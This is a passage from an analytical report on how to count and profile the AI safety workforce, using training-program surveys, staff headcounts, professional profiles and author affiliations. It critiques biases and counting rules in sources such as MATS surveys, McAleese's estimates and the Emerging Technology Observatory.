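ARENA lists participants as coming from the UK, the EU, the US, Scandinavia, Canada, Russia, Turkey, Argentina and Poland. This shows that the program reaches beyond Britain and the US, but ARENA doesn't say how many people came from each place. Some of the places overlap, as Poland is in the EU, and "coming from" could mean nationality or current residence. The MATS analyses of applicant composition cover gender, race, education and enrollment, but not country. Fellows' work locations during the program wouldn't show where they normally live, because nearly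 all of them work in Berkeley or London.

AI Safety Camp's budget gives an indirect clue about where its participants live. In a funding appeal, the camp set aside up to $28,000 for team members in low-income countries for its tenth round, at $1,000 each plus a 9% fee, enough for about 25 people. That figure isn't a count of participants from those countries, because the budget was a maximum and the camp offers stipends only to people who say the money would help their work.

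The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), a remote, part-time program, offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, one project drew 249 applications in fall 2025. Applications and applicants need separate counts because anyone who applied to five projects would appear five times in the sum of the project totals. If men applied to more projects on average than women did, women would also make up a smaller share of applications than of applicants.

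SPAR is open to people who can't move to Berkeley for a summer, so its applicants could differ from those of MATS even if everyone had heard of both programs. Comparisons with BlueDot Impact's courses, the London program LASR Labs, the Pivotal and ERA fellowships, or Anthropic Fellows need the same caution. The share of women among people who sign up for an online course is not comparable with the share among fellows at an AI company, and an average of the two would not describe either group.

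Smaller programs often lose people at each stage too. AI Safety Collab, which runs a course in moderated groups, had 118 applicants in winter 2023. Of these, 63 attended at least one session and about 18 answered the feedback survey. In its summer round, about 8 of 60 active participants answered the survey, so background data from the feedback forms would cover only a small share of them, probably the keener ones.

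### People who appear more than once

Adding up programs' figures counts some people more than once. ARENA advertises that its alumni have gone on to MATS, LASR and Pivotal, and MATS profiles an alumnus who also did research at SPAR. Another alumnus took part in MATS in both summer 2022 and winter 2023. These examples were chosen for promotion, so they show that overlap exists but not how common it is.

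MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* finds that about 26% of applicants to cohort 10 had applied before. At least one stream ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. MATS encourages rejected applicants to try again, so the 7,022 completed applications to cohorts 6 to 10 may have come from far fewer people. The form asked only whether someone had applied before, not when or how often, so the answers don't give the number of distinct people.

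Overlap between programs can distort percentages as well as totals. Suppose two programs each have 100 alumni, 30 of them women, and 40 people attended both, four of them women. Both programs correctly report 30% women, but 56 of their 160 distinct alumni are women, or 35%. An analyst needs names or some other way to match people across programs to detect the difference, and programs have good privacy reasons not to publish such data.

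### What alumni surveys measure

Alumni surveys ask what former participants are doing now, so they seem to connect training programs with the workforce. But replying is voluntary, and someone with a new job at a safety organization may be more willing to reply than someone who gave up looking.

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs. It reported answers from 72 people, or 46%, which implies about 157 alumni in all. Of the respondents, 78% described their current work as AI alignment research or a closely related activity. The share among all alumni could be as low as 36%, if none of the nonrespondents did such work, or as high as 90%, if all of them did. The true share is probably well inside that range, and most likely below 78% if alumni doing such work were more willing to answer.

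The timing of responses may have affected the report's results. One of the 72 respondents (1.4%) was working on AI capabilities, or making AI more powerful. Two more people who chose that category completed the survey in September, too late to be included in the statistics. Two late responses are weak evidence, and the category may not fit well, since one of the three alumni described the job as "Alignment and pretraining". But late respondents are sometimes more like people who never answer, so it would be useful to compare their jobs with everyone else's.

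A second survey, in the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 responses. While recruiting for summer 2026, MATS said it had trained more than 450 researchers, so the respondents were perhaps a quarter of its alumni. MATS could analyze 106 of the responses, divided into nine groups of 4 to 20 people, and warns that they lean heavily toward engaged and successful alumni. In the smallest group, one different answer would change any percentage by 25 points.

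MATS probably made errors when coding the employment answers, which is a worse problem than the sample size. In one group of 18, the table records 94% at an AI safety organization and 100% at a frontier AI company. Some companies could count as both, but it is hard to believe that all 18 people worked at a frontier company. In the commentary, employment at safety organizations is 50% to 80% or more, but in the table it is at least 83% in every group. MATS also counted blank answers as "no", which would lower other results, such as the share with funding.

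MATS says on its website that 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security. An earlier MATS advertisement gave 80% for alumni who graduated before 2025. The newer figure adds the 2025 cohorts, some of whose members may have gone back to finish a degree, so the difference isn't evidence of a decline. MATS gives no response rate or method for the 75%, which could come from a survey, from checking professional profiles or from both. Even if the figure is right, a quarter of alumni don't work in those areas, so counting all alumni as AI safety workers would overstate what MATS has added to the field.

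## Headcounts from staff lists, professional profiles and field maps

An analyst can count employers' current staff rather than ask former fellows where they ended up. The best-known counts are by Stephen McAleese, who posted them on the EA Forum and LessWrong. He estimated that AI safety had about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2022 and, in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, about 1,100 in September 2025.

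| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 |
| Policy, governance, advocacy and other work | 100 | 500 |
| **Total** | 400 | 1,100 |

The tables behind the 2025 total give each organization's name, founding year, type of work and FTEs, but not its country or its staff's backgrounds. They still help measure the field's makeup, because looking up staff requires a list of employers, and each employer's size determines how much its staff affect the overall percentages.

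### From staff pages to a total

The analyst lists the organizations, reads their staff pages and decides which roles count. If an organization also does other work, the analyst has to estimate what share of its staff work on safety. The last steps are to convert part-time staff to FTEs and add everything up:

headcount = sum over all organizations of (staff × share working on safety × average fraction of a full-time job)

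The share of an organization's staff who work on safety is usually the hardest figure to find. An error of ten percentage points changes the total by two people at a 20-person safety nonprofit, while an error of one point changes it by 50 at a company with 5,000 employees.

McAleese found organizations with Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports, and then visited their websites. When readers asked how the headcounts were estimated, McAleese said that each organization's final figure was an intuitive guess based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work.

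The guessing shows in how many of the figures are round numbers. Of the 114 entries in the two tables, 62 are multiples of five, and these hold 71% of the FTEs. If the last digits were evenly spread, about a fifth of the entries would be. Demographers treat the same pattern in census ages as a sign that people didn't know their exact age. Rounding needn't bias the total, because some guesses will be too high and others too low, but the tables are much less precise than they look.

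In December 2022, 80,000 Hours published a count with unusually explicit rules about which roles to include. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* excludes people still training for the field and engineers whose AI systems might be useful for safety research but mainly serve another purpose. It counts only time spent on existential risks from AI, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

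### How much depends on a few companies

McAleese's technical table lists 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. These four guesses make up 15% of the 604 technical FTEs at organizations still active in 2025. The non-technical table adds 10 each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Across both tables, the four companies account for about a tenth of the whole field.

A later Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, March 2026), gives a much higher "rough estimate" of safety staffing at the leading companies. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, the estimate is about 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The estimate includes about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

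McAleese's tables list 105 FTEs at the same four companies, none of them at xAI. Replacing the 105 with 373 would raise the field's total by about a quarter, to roughly 1,360, and the four companies' share from 10% to 27%. It would probably also raise the share of the field in San Francisco and London, where these companies employ many of their researchers.

OpenAI's safety staff can't plausibly have grown from 25 to 200 in six months, so the two counts must define safety work differently or one of them is badly wrong. Mentat points out that the column leaves "safety role" undefined, although alignment research, red-teaming, policy, and trust and safety (mostly preventing abuse by users) are different jobs. A narrow definition can produce a very different count for the same company. Fortune (2024) described an exodus of OpenAI researchers working on the safety of artificial general intelligence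 (AGI), AI that could match people at most tasks. Its source, former employee Daniel Kokotajlo, was referring to people "primarily focused on thinking about AGI safety and preparedness", who would be only part of a group of 200.

The percentage in the column also depends on the denominator. About 373 people are 3.4% of 11,000 employees, but about 7% of the around 5,000 researchers at top AI companies, a figure given in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Hiring for other jobs can also lower the share of all employees who work on safety, even if no one leaves a safety team. Epoch AI, a research group, found that sales and related jobs grew from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles within a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's.

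Other public records of company staff are also incomplete. Google's technical report on its Gemini 1.5 model names 1,135 contributors, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* finds that Anthropic and xAI don't provide enough detail for a similar count. An analyst could instead use the safety share of a company's publications. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* takes this approach, but lists as its biggest flaw that it gives every publication equal weight, whether it took two people a week or thirty people a year.

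Companies could settle most of this by publishing staff numbers by team, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes. The aim is to track how far AI is replacing researchers, and the proposal excludes staff who build products on top of existing models. Analysts would still have to decide whether a trust and safety team belongs in a count of AI safety workers.

### Corrections from people who work there

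Some commenters on McAleese's post had inside knowledge of the organizations. The table compares the 2025 list with their figures and two later ones.

| Organization | FTEs in the 2025 list | Other figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 (15 technical) | About 200, from the column that Mentat summarizes |
| UK AI Security Institute | 75 (50 technical) | Over 100 technical staff, from its parent department |
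| Google DeepMind | 40 (30 technical) | At least 40 on the safety team, from a reader |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Berkeley | 10 | About 18 technical, from a researcher there |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | 25 | Perhaps 6, from a researcher there |

The Leverhulme Centre covers a broad range of ethics and humanities topics, and the researcher there guessed that about a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very powerful AI. McAleese's 2022 estimate for the institute started at 10, with a range of 5 to 70, and fell to 5 and then 4 as readers objected. In 2025 McAleese offered to lower the new figure, but the table still has 25, just as it still has 10 for CHAI. Accepting both corrections would reduce the total by only 11 FTEs, but it would change the split by country more, adding eight in California and removing 19 in Britain.

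The same Cambridge researcher asked why the non-technical list included Google DeepMind but not the other big AI companies. McAleese promised to add more. The list now includes OpenAI but not Anthropic.

The CHAI researcher's main criticism was that the post estimates "the number of people working at AI safety organizations", which leaves out many academics who do safety work without belonging to such an organization or calling it AI safety. The total also includes some staff of safety organizations who do other work, but he expected this overcount to be smaller than the undercount. McAleese agreed and suggested adding an "other" category.

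He also thought the list was missing many Chinese groups, including some that call their own work AI safety. At least four entries are clearly Chinese, and together they have 33 FTEs, or 3% of the total. Concordia AI's 2026 count of 28 key research groups in China suggests the gap is large. The list is therefore poor evidence that few AI safety researchers work in China.

### Has the field nearly tripled?

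An increase from 400 to 1,100 FTEs in three years implies annual growth of 40% overall, and 71% for non-technical FTEs. McAleese's fitted models show lower annual growth, at 21% for technical FTEs and about 30% for non-technical ones. Much of the difference probably comes from changes in the lists. The Leverhulme Centre's listed FTEs rose sixfold, which accounts for about 20 of the 400 additional non-technical FTEs, but nothing suggests that the centre itself grew that much. Another change lowered the apparent growth, because the 2025 list replaced a row of about 80 independent researchers, academics and trainees in the 2022 count with a few named individuals.

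The fitted growth rates are also doubtful, because the model overstates the field's early size and so makes growth look slower than it was. McAleese assumed that every organization has had its current size since it was founded, so the model counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought it had at most 30 people, while the model has about 50, and McAleese agreed that the model's figure was too high.

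Another reader noticed that the 2025 analysis gives higher numbers for past years than the 2022 one did. The reader reasoned that if each new search finds people who were already working in the field, the true number today could be one and a half times or twice the current estimate. McAleese replied that the wider search and the new assumption about constant size might each explain part of the revision.

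The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety*, an annual survey of research projects, shows how much a count can depend on search effort. Its *Methodology* page reports about 800 links to papers and posts in the 2025 edition, up from 300 the year before, because "we looked harder and the field has grown". It puts the field's growth at around 20% a year, which would have raised the number of links only to 360, so most of the increase came from looking harder.

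McAleese's 2025 list seems to be the most recent full list. 80,000 Hours has since raised its estimate to "a few thousand people", as quoted in *What do I mean by AI Safety?*. A year of growth at 20% would raise McAleese's total to only about 1,300, so 80,000 Hours is probably counting a wider group.

### AI Watch and other directories

80,000 Hours based its 2022 estimate on three counts of people in the field. One used AI Watch, a public database of people and organizations in AI safety. Another adapted an estimate by Gavin Leech that includes a share of academic computer science, and the third adapted McAleese's 2022 list. The last row of the table is the geometric mean of the three (the cube root of their product), which a single high estimate raises less than it would raise an ordinary average.

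| Method | Technical FTEs | Governance and strategy FTEs | Governance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch staff lists | 196 | 151 | 44% |
| Leech's estimate, adapted | 580 | 100 | 15% |
| McAleese's list, adapted | 267 | 81 | 23% |
| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 | 26% |

80,000 Hours rounded the result to 400 people, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. AI Watch and McAleese's list give almost the same total (347 and 348), but very different shares of governance staff. If women were 20% of technical staff and 40% of governance staff, they would be 29% of the field according to AI Watch and 25% according to McAleese's list.

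The 80,000 Hours post warns that AI Watch could miss organizations, count people twice or include people who have left. A reader who checked the database in 2022 couldn't find several well-known researchers or the Alignment Research Center, which was already prominent. Support staff are even harder to count. Using the ratio of researchers to all staff in AI Watch, 80,000 Hours estimated a mean of 770, with an interval of 2 to 2,357.

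Field maps list projects rather than people. The map on AISafety.com sorts its entries into 16 categories, including blogs, podcasts, newsletters and "capabilities research", according to *Map of AI Safety v2*. An entry must aim to reduce existential risk from AI, have produced at least one output toward that aim, and still be active, according to *AI Safety World*. The map's editors sometimes make exceptions for new projects whose founders have a good track record. They usually group individuals with their organization, and they list an organization only once if it does almost nothing besides run a training program.

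These rules exclude a university group that works on making models more robust but never mentions existential risk. New projects may also be left out until they have produced something. Projects that have ended can stay listed, because some fade out without an announcement and the editors rely partly on readers to suggest changes. The editors move projects they know have ended to a section called the graveyard, which an analyst could count by mistake. It can also be unclear whether an organization has closed. McAleese's technical list records the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as closing in 2024, but the institute had only changed direction, and the non-technical list includes it as an advocacy group.

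The *Shallow Review* is organized by research agenda, which helps classify people whose employers do many kinds of work. Each agenda has an estimated number of FTEs and "some names". The same person can appear under several agendas, so adding up the names could count people twice. The names also include some unexpected people. The entry on pragmatic interpretability in *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the philosopher David Chalmers, neither of whom would appear on a list of full-time interpretability researchers.

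### Head offices and homes

Counting a map's entries by country gives a one-person project as much weight as a government institute. In McAleese's technical table, 39 of the 69 organizations (57%) have five FTEs or fewer, and together they account for only 21% of the FTEs. A country with many tiny groups would therefore have a larger share of the entries than of the staff.

Weighting organizations by size doesn't fully solve the problem, because staff may live far from the head office. Suppose that an invented nonprofit has its head office in San Francisco and employs 20 people. Half of them work remotely or from a small London office, and some of those abroad are part-time:

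| Country | Staff by head office | Staff by residence | FTEs by residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 (100%) | 10 (50%) | 10 (56%) |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 5 (25%) | 5 (28%) |
| Germany | 0 | 2 (10%) | 1.5 (8%) |
| India | 0 | 2 (10%) | 1 (6%) |
| Brazil | 0 | 1 (5%) | 0.5 (3%) |
| **Total** | 20 | 20 | 18 |

People in India and Brazil make up 15% of the staff, about 8% of the FTEs and none of the head-office count. An analyst with a staff page that lists only names and job titles would have only the first column. None of the columns shows where people come from. For example, the ten in the United States could all be immigrants.

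### Professional profiles and job advertisements

Professional profiles can supply the missing locations. LinkedIn members usually list their jobs, education and home region, and companies such as Revelio Labs and Lightcast compile profiles in bulk, standardize the job titles and sell the data. But members describe their own skills. The OECD's *LinkedIn data* explains that LinkedIn recognizes more than 41,000 skills and sorts them into 249 groups. Data broken down by these groups could easily fail to distinguish a field as small as AI safety.

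A keyword search for "safety" misses the many safety researchers at AI companies who have titles such as "research scientist" or "member of technical staff". It also finds people who inspect factories, monitor the side effects of drugs or moderate social media. Because the AI safety field is tiny, even a low error rate can produce more wrong matches than correct ones. Suppose that a database of a million profiles includes 1,000 AI safety workers, and that a search finds 70% of them but also wrongly matches 0.5% of everyone else. It would return 700 correct profiles and about 5,000 wrong ones. Any share of women calculated from these results would mostly reflect people who work outside AI safety.

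Job advertisements are also hard to match to AI safety work. Lightcast counts an advertisement as an AI job if it lists at least one AI-related skill, and its definition includes AI ethics and governance, according to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026). The data leave out jobs that employers don't advertise online, which could exclude a small nonprofit that hires through its own contacts. Bittle's *Few Employers Ask for “Ethical AI” Skills in Job Postings*, written for Lightcast, reports that only 0.47% of 113,568 US AI advertisements, or about 530, used terms such as "responsible AI" and "ethical AI". Some of those may be for ordinary engineers, while an advertisement for an alignment researcher might not use any of these terms.

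A classifier that uses the full text of each advertisement could do better. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita used one to find about 1.6 million US advertisements for AI development jobs posted since 2010. Someone could train a similar classifier to find safety jobs, but they would first have to label enough examples by hand, which would mean deciding whether a trust and safety engineer counts as working in AI safety.

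Profile data also cover some countries much better than others. The OECD normally requires LinkedIn to cover at least 40% of a country's labor force before including it in international comparisons. It makes an exception for India because of the country's economic importance, but warns that the Indian figures may be less complete. China is a bigger problem because LinkedIn closed its last app for the mainland in 2023. Staff who came to a government institute from an intelligence agency may have good reasons not to keep a public profile, and independent researchers may not bother to keep one. Profiles also go out of date because people don't have to record that they have left a job.

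Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of AI safety workers by gender, country or education based on professional profiles. The nearest study, *How much technical talent is there?* (2026), covers people who could join the field rather than those already in it. It looked for machine learning researchers at 403 consulting companies with about 3.3 million employees in total. Its median estimate is 1,121 highly technical researchers, with an 80% interval of 252 to 3,165, though it notes that resumes are a noisy sign of competence and that LinkedIn may represent companies in some regions poorly. Eight of the companies took part in a trial of actual work, and five earned at least a conditional recommendation for technical safety work, which suggests that some of this talent is usable.

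An analyst could still learn a good deal by looking up everyone on the staff pages of known safety organizations. Employer and role are usually easy to find, and many people's profiles give their location and degrees. The country of a first degree is only weak evidence of where someone grew up, since many students go abroad. Some people list pronouns, but they may not be representative, and the analyst would have to guess everyone else's gender. Profiles almost never include self-described ethnicity.

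## Author affiliations in published research

An *affiliation* is the organization an author lists on a paper, which shows where the author worked at the time. Researchers without a public profile may still list one, so author lists cover many people whom staff lists and professional profiles miss, including academics in China.

### From a paper to a country

An analyst gathers papers from a database or from conference proceedings and decides which ones are about AI safety, usually with keywords or a trained classifier. The analyst then reads each author's affiliation, which may be free text such as "AI Team - Google Research", matches it to a known organization, looks up that organization's country, and counts the results.

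Matching authors' affiliations to organizations often goes wrong. OpenAlex, a free research database that many such counts rely on, looks organizations up in the public Research Organization Registry. According to OpenAlex's *Raw affiliation strings*, its software most often misses or misassigns organizations that have no entry there. A new safety nonprofit is presumably less likely to have an entry than an old university, and an author who writes "independent researcher" names no organization to match. Wrong matches can be worse than missing ones. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* warns that an error can delay a grant or trigger an inquiry into a foreign tie "that never existed".

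The analyst also needs a rule for papers with authors in several countries. *Whole counting* credits a paper fully to every country on it, and *fractional counting* divides the credit among the authors. Suppose a paper has two authors at the University of Texas and one at the University of Tokyo:

| Rule | United States | Japan | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole counting | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fractional counting | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

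Whole counting credits a paper in full to every country where one of its authors works, while fractional counting divides the credit according to each country's share of the authors. If a dataset contains one paper with two authors in the United States and one in Japan, and another with a single author in Japan, whole counting gives the United States 50% and Japan 100%. Fractional counting gives them 33% and 67%. Whole-count shares can add up to more than 100%, and they favor countries whose researchers often write with colleagues abroad.

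Neither rule gives the distribution of people. Under fractional counting, someone who writes alone gets as much credit as a team of 50.

### The Emerging Technology Observatory

The most often cited count of safety papers by country comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of CSET at Georgetown University. Its online dashboard, the Research Almanac, currently covers English-language articles published between 2019 and 2024. The last column below gives each country's share of the top 10% of articles by citations in each year.

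| Country | Safety articles | Share of all | Growth, 2019–2024 | Share of most cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 2% |

These figures use whole counting. Germany's lead over Britain is only 117 articles, and Britain is ahead among the most cited.

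The Observatory's definition is very broad, covering research on ensuring that AI systems "perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. That includes explaining a model's decisions, removing bias, and keeping a system reliable when its input is noisy, so a paper on whether a driverless car can recognize pedestrians in fog would probably qualify. The German car-parts maker Bosch is among the ten companies with the most articles, while OpenAI and Anthropic are not. The definition leaves out most work on privacy and is less likely to include public policy research, even research that discusses AI safety, so a country's total may include few of its policy researchers.

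A classifier applies this definition to titles and abstracts. According to the Observatory's *Documentation* for the underlying database, staff built it by labeling 2,806 articles by hand and writing 83 rules, mostly keyword matches. The rules gave rough labels to a larger set of articles, and staff trained a statistical model on those rough labels. Two people who independently labeled the same 256 articles agreed on 75% of them.

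In testing, 73.1% of the articles the classifier marked as safety were safety articles according to the staff (its precision), and it found 79.8% of the safety articles in the test set (its recall). The published shares imply a total of roughly 56,000 articles. If the same rates held throughout, about 15,000 of these wouldn't belong, and the classifier would have missed about 10,000 others. The two errors nearly cancel in the total, but they could still distort the country shares, for example if the wrongly included articles came mostly from one country.

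The true precision may be lower. Some of the hand-labeled articles came from safety-related conferences and workshops, where an article marked as safety is more likely to be about safety. In the full database, only about 3% of AI articles are marked as safety, so false positives could make up a larger share of them, as in a keyword search of professional profiles.

The Observatory's *Documentation* for the Almanac lists several gaps in coverage. The Almanac includes only articles with an English title or abstract, partly because Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publication data hard to obtain. It leaves out unreleased research, which may include a good deal of company and military work. Articles with no recorded affiliation stay in the total but may not count toward any country, which lowers every country's share.

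The Almanac doesn't state how many safety articles have no recorded country, but the published counts suggest there are many. The ten leading countries have 31,796 articles between them, about 57% of the total, even with some international articles counted twice. If every remaining article had a country, about 25 more countries would each have to have published as much as Japan, which is tenth. It is much more likely that thousands of articles have no recorded country. If 30% of all articles had none, the US share would rise from 21% of all articles to 30% of those with a country.

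### Why the US share differs between releases

Earlier releases gave the United States a much larger share. The table combines the current figures with those in the Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* and *Still a drop in the bucket*. Most of the counts are approximate because those two posts give only rounded totals and percentages.

| Period | All safety articles | US share | US articles | China share | Chinese articles |
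|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 30,000 | 40% | 12,000 | 12% | 3,600 |
| 2018–2023 | 45,000 | 30% | 13,500 | 12% | 5,400 |
| 2019–2024 | 56,000 | 21% | 11,829 | 12% | 6,772 |

Each period differs from the next by only one year at either end. That is too little to produce such large changes, so the figures are not good evidence that the United States has lost half its share of safety research, or that the lost share went somewhere other than China.

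The US count fell by about 1,700 between the second and third releases, and the Observatory must have revised its figures for years it had already covered. If only the period had changed, American organizations would have published about 1,700 more safety articles in 2018 than in 2024. But the latest release shows US output growing by 66% from 2019 to 2024, so output would have had to fall by more than half between 2018 and 2019, when the field was growing quickly.

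The change between the first two releases is nearly as hard to believe. The total rose by about 15,000 articles and the US count by about 1,500. If the figures for the years both releases cover had stayed the same, the US share would have fallen from an average of 40% up to 2022 to roughly 15% in 2023. Either the Observatory revised the earlier years here too, or many of the new articles had no country assigned when it counted them.

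The Observatory's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes a new system for identifying authors' organizations, which added more than 3.5 million country affiliations to the database. It says some publication counts fell because the new system corrected countries and affiliations. This is consistent with a fall in the US count, though the Observatory doesn't say which countries lost articles or how many.

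At the same time, the Observatory stopped using Web of Science, a commercial database, and lost about 7% of its publications. It checked that the loss was fairly even across regions and fields, which would barely change shares. A 7% cut would lower the earlier US count only to about 12,600, still above the current figure.

These changes came before the latest release, which *Still a drop in the bucket* appears to predate. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* confirms that the 2019–2024 figures use the new affiliation data. The notes may therefore help explain the drop from 30% to 21%, but not the earlier drop from 40% to 30%. The Observatory said little about the earlier drop. Between the same two releases, the US share of the most cited articles fell from 58% to 44%. *Still a drop in the bucket* describes this as a drop of "a couple percentage points" relative to Europe and says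 it may not be meaningful.

Missing affiliations can't fully explain the changes either. If articles from every country were equally likely to lose their affiliation, all shares would shrink in proportion, and the ratio of US to Chinese articles would stay the same. Instead, the ratio fell from 3.3 to 2.5 to 1.7. The shares for AI research as a whole also changed much less. The US share of all AI articles fell from 18% in 2017–2022, according to the Observatory's *The state of global AI research*, to 14% in the Observatory's current table, while China's stayed at 25%. If the US share of safety articles had fallen in the same proportion, it would now be 31%.

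Some of the difference may be real. Within the latest release, US output grew more slowly than that of any other country in the top ten. China's grew so much faster that the number of US articles per Chinese article fell by 64% between 2019 and 2024. This is better evidence of a shift than a comparison of the three releases, because the latest release applies the same methods to every year.

The estimate of US growth still depends on 2024, the year with the least complete data. The Observatory warns that the most recent two years may have serious gaps, and OpenAlex, one of its five sources, is missing many affiliations. Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, examined 13 million journal articles in the database. In a copy from September 2025, 95% of articles published in 2023 named an institution, but only 61% of those from 2025 did, and the decline began with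 articles from 2024. A new version of the database, released that November, had even lower coverage. The problem was worst for journals from Elsevier, the largest publisher in the sample. Safety researchers publish heavily at conferences and as preprints, so Jahn's percentages may not apply to their work, but if affiliations were missing more often from American articles, US growth would look too slow.

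The Observatory could settle most of this by recalculating the older periods with its current data. Outsiders can't, because the database contains licensed material and isn't public. They could instead start with a dataset from COMET (2026), a project that used a language model to extract affiliations from every paper on the preprint server arXiv up to December 2025. COMET describes it as the first open data of its kind. Until someone does this work, the 21% is usable as a rough figure for 2019–2024, but the sequence of 40%, 30% and 21% doesn't measure a decline in American safety research.

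### Papers at three machine learning conferences

A tracker released in July 2026 avoids some of these problems by covering far fewer papers and applying one method to all of them. It covers the 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the leading machine learning conferences. It used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort each paper into one of four classes based on its title and abstract. The safety class covers misalignment and risks from the most advanced systems. The Observatory would count fairness and most work on explainability and reliability as safety, but the tracker puts them in separate classes.

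| Conference year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |
| **Total** | 2,328 | 55,794 | 4.2% |

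Three-quarters of the safety papers are from 2025 and 2026, so any breakdown of the whole set by country or gender would mostly describe recent authors. It would also give little information about policy staff, since only 26 of the 2,328 papers concern policy and governance, compared with 657 on interpretability.

The tracker then searched the full text of the safety papers for a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders, and used a language model to check each match. The search covered affiliations and acknowledgments, where researchers thank funders. The full text was available for 954 of the 999 safety papers from 2026, and 150 of these (16%) had a link to something on the list.

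That share used to be higher. The roughly 600 linked papers across all years imply a figure of about 33% for 2019 to 2025. The tracker describes the share as "slightly shrinking", which understates a fall by half, although incomplete access to the latest ICML papers could explain some of the fall. The number of linked papers has grown, but the number of unlinked papers has grown much faster.

The 16% is a lower bound because the search could find only organizations on the list and read only the affiliations on the first page and the beginning of the acknowledgments. It would miss a mentor thanked in an appendix, for example. The tracker estimates that it missed around 10% of the organizational affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the figure to about 17%, and if all 45 papers it couldn't retrieve also had links, the figure would be 21%. It could be higher still if the list leaves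 out many organizations, as the 2025 headcount did.

One coauthor at Google DeepMind or a grant from a listed funder is enough to link a paper to the network, so some of its authors may not belong to the safety community. The fraction of authors within the network could therefore be smaller than the fraction of papers.

This matters a lot for surveys that circulate through the same organizations and their online groups. A survey that reached only the people on linked papers would probably miss most people who wrote recent conference papers on safety, and collecting more responses from inside the network wouldn't fix that.

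Someone who runs such a survey could reply that many of the missing authors aren't concerned about catastrophe and so aren't really AI safety researchers. The tracker scores each safety paper on seven points for how directly it addresses safety, and its data are public, so an analyst could partly test this reply by repeating the count with only the highest-scoring papers. If most of those papers also had no link, it would be hard to dismiss their authors as outsiders to the field.

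The ranking of organizations in the tracker also depends on the counting rule. When every affiliation counts, companies appear to dominate, with Google DeepMind on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. When each paper is assigned only to the organization that seems to have led it, DeepMind's count falls to 42, and MATS, a training fellowship for newcomers, comes first with 48. Company researchers often advise or join projects that others lead. The second ranking is less reliable than it looks, because the tracker acknowledges applying the rule more loosely to universities and nonprofits than to companies.

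### Keyword studies of company research

Company research requires extra searching because some companies publish mainly on their own websites. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025 and found no papers from Anthropic in OpenAlex. A country or employer count based on OpenAlex alone would therefore leave out one of the largest employers of safety researchers.

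Strauss and colleagues took Anthropic's and OpenAI's work from the companies' websites and searched OpenAlex for the rest. The OpenAlex search required a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in the title or abstract, so it could easily miss a safety paper on game-playing agents. The researchers then used OpenAI's o3-mini model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies.

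The study gives 9,439 as the total number of papers on generative AI, but its table lists 6,104 from universities and 2,157 from companies, which add up to 8,261. The difference of 1,178 equals the number of safety papers, so the larger total probably counts them twice. Safety would then be about 14% of the research in the sample, not 12%.

For most of their analysis, Strauss and colleagues used fractional counting, so a paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI. This reduced the universities' total by 41% and the companies' by 29%, which means that counting whole papers had slightly favored the universities. They assigned each author only one affiliation, giving priority to the eleven institutions in the study when an author listed several. A professor with posts at both Stanford and a university in Beijing would count only for Stanford.

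Publication datasets can miss even very well-known papers. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data seemed to omit OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. They had only an earlier version with no citations recorded. Such an omission hardly affects a count of papers, but it matters to anyone who uses citations to identify leading researchers.

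The study can't show where safety researchers work in general, because it covers only eleven institutions chosen in advance. A company's publication count also may not reflect its staffing. Google DeepMind's publications dropped steeply between 2023 and 2024. Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that the company may be holding back research for competitive reasons, and add that it has shifted from pure research toward its Gemini product. During such a period, a safety team could appear to shrink in publication counts without losing any staff.

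### Papers, people and nationalities

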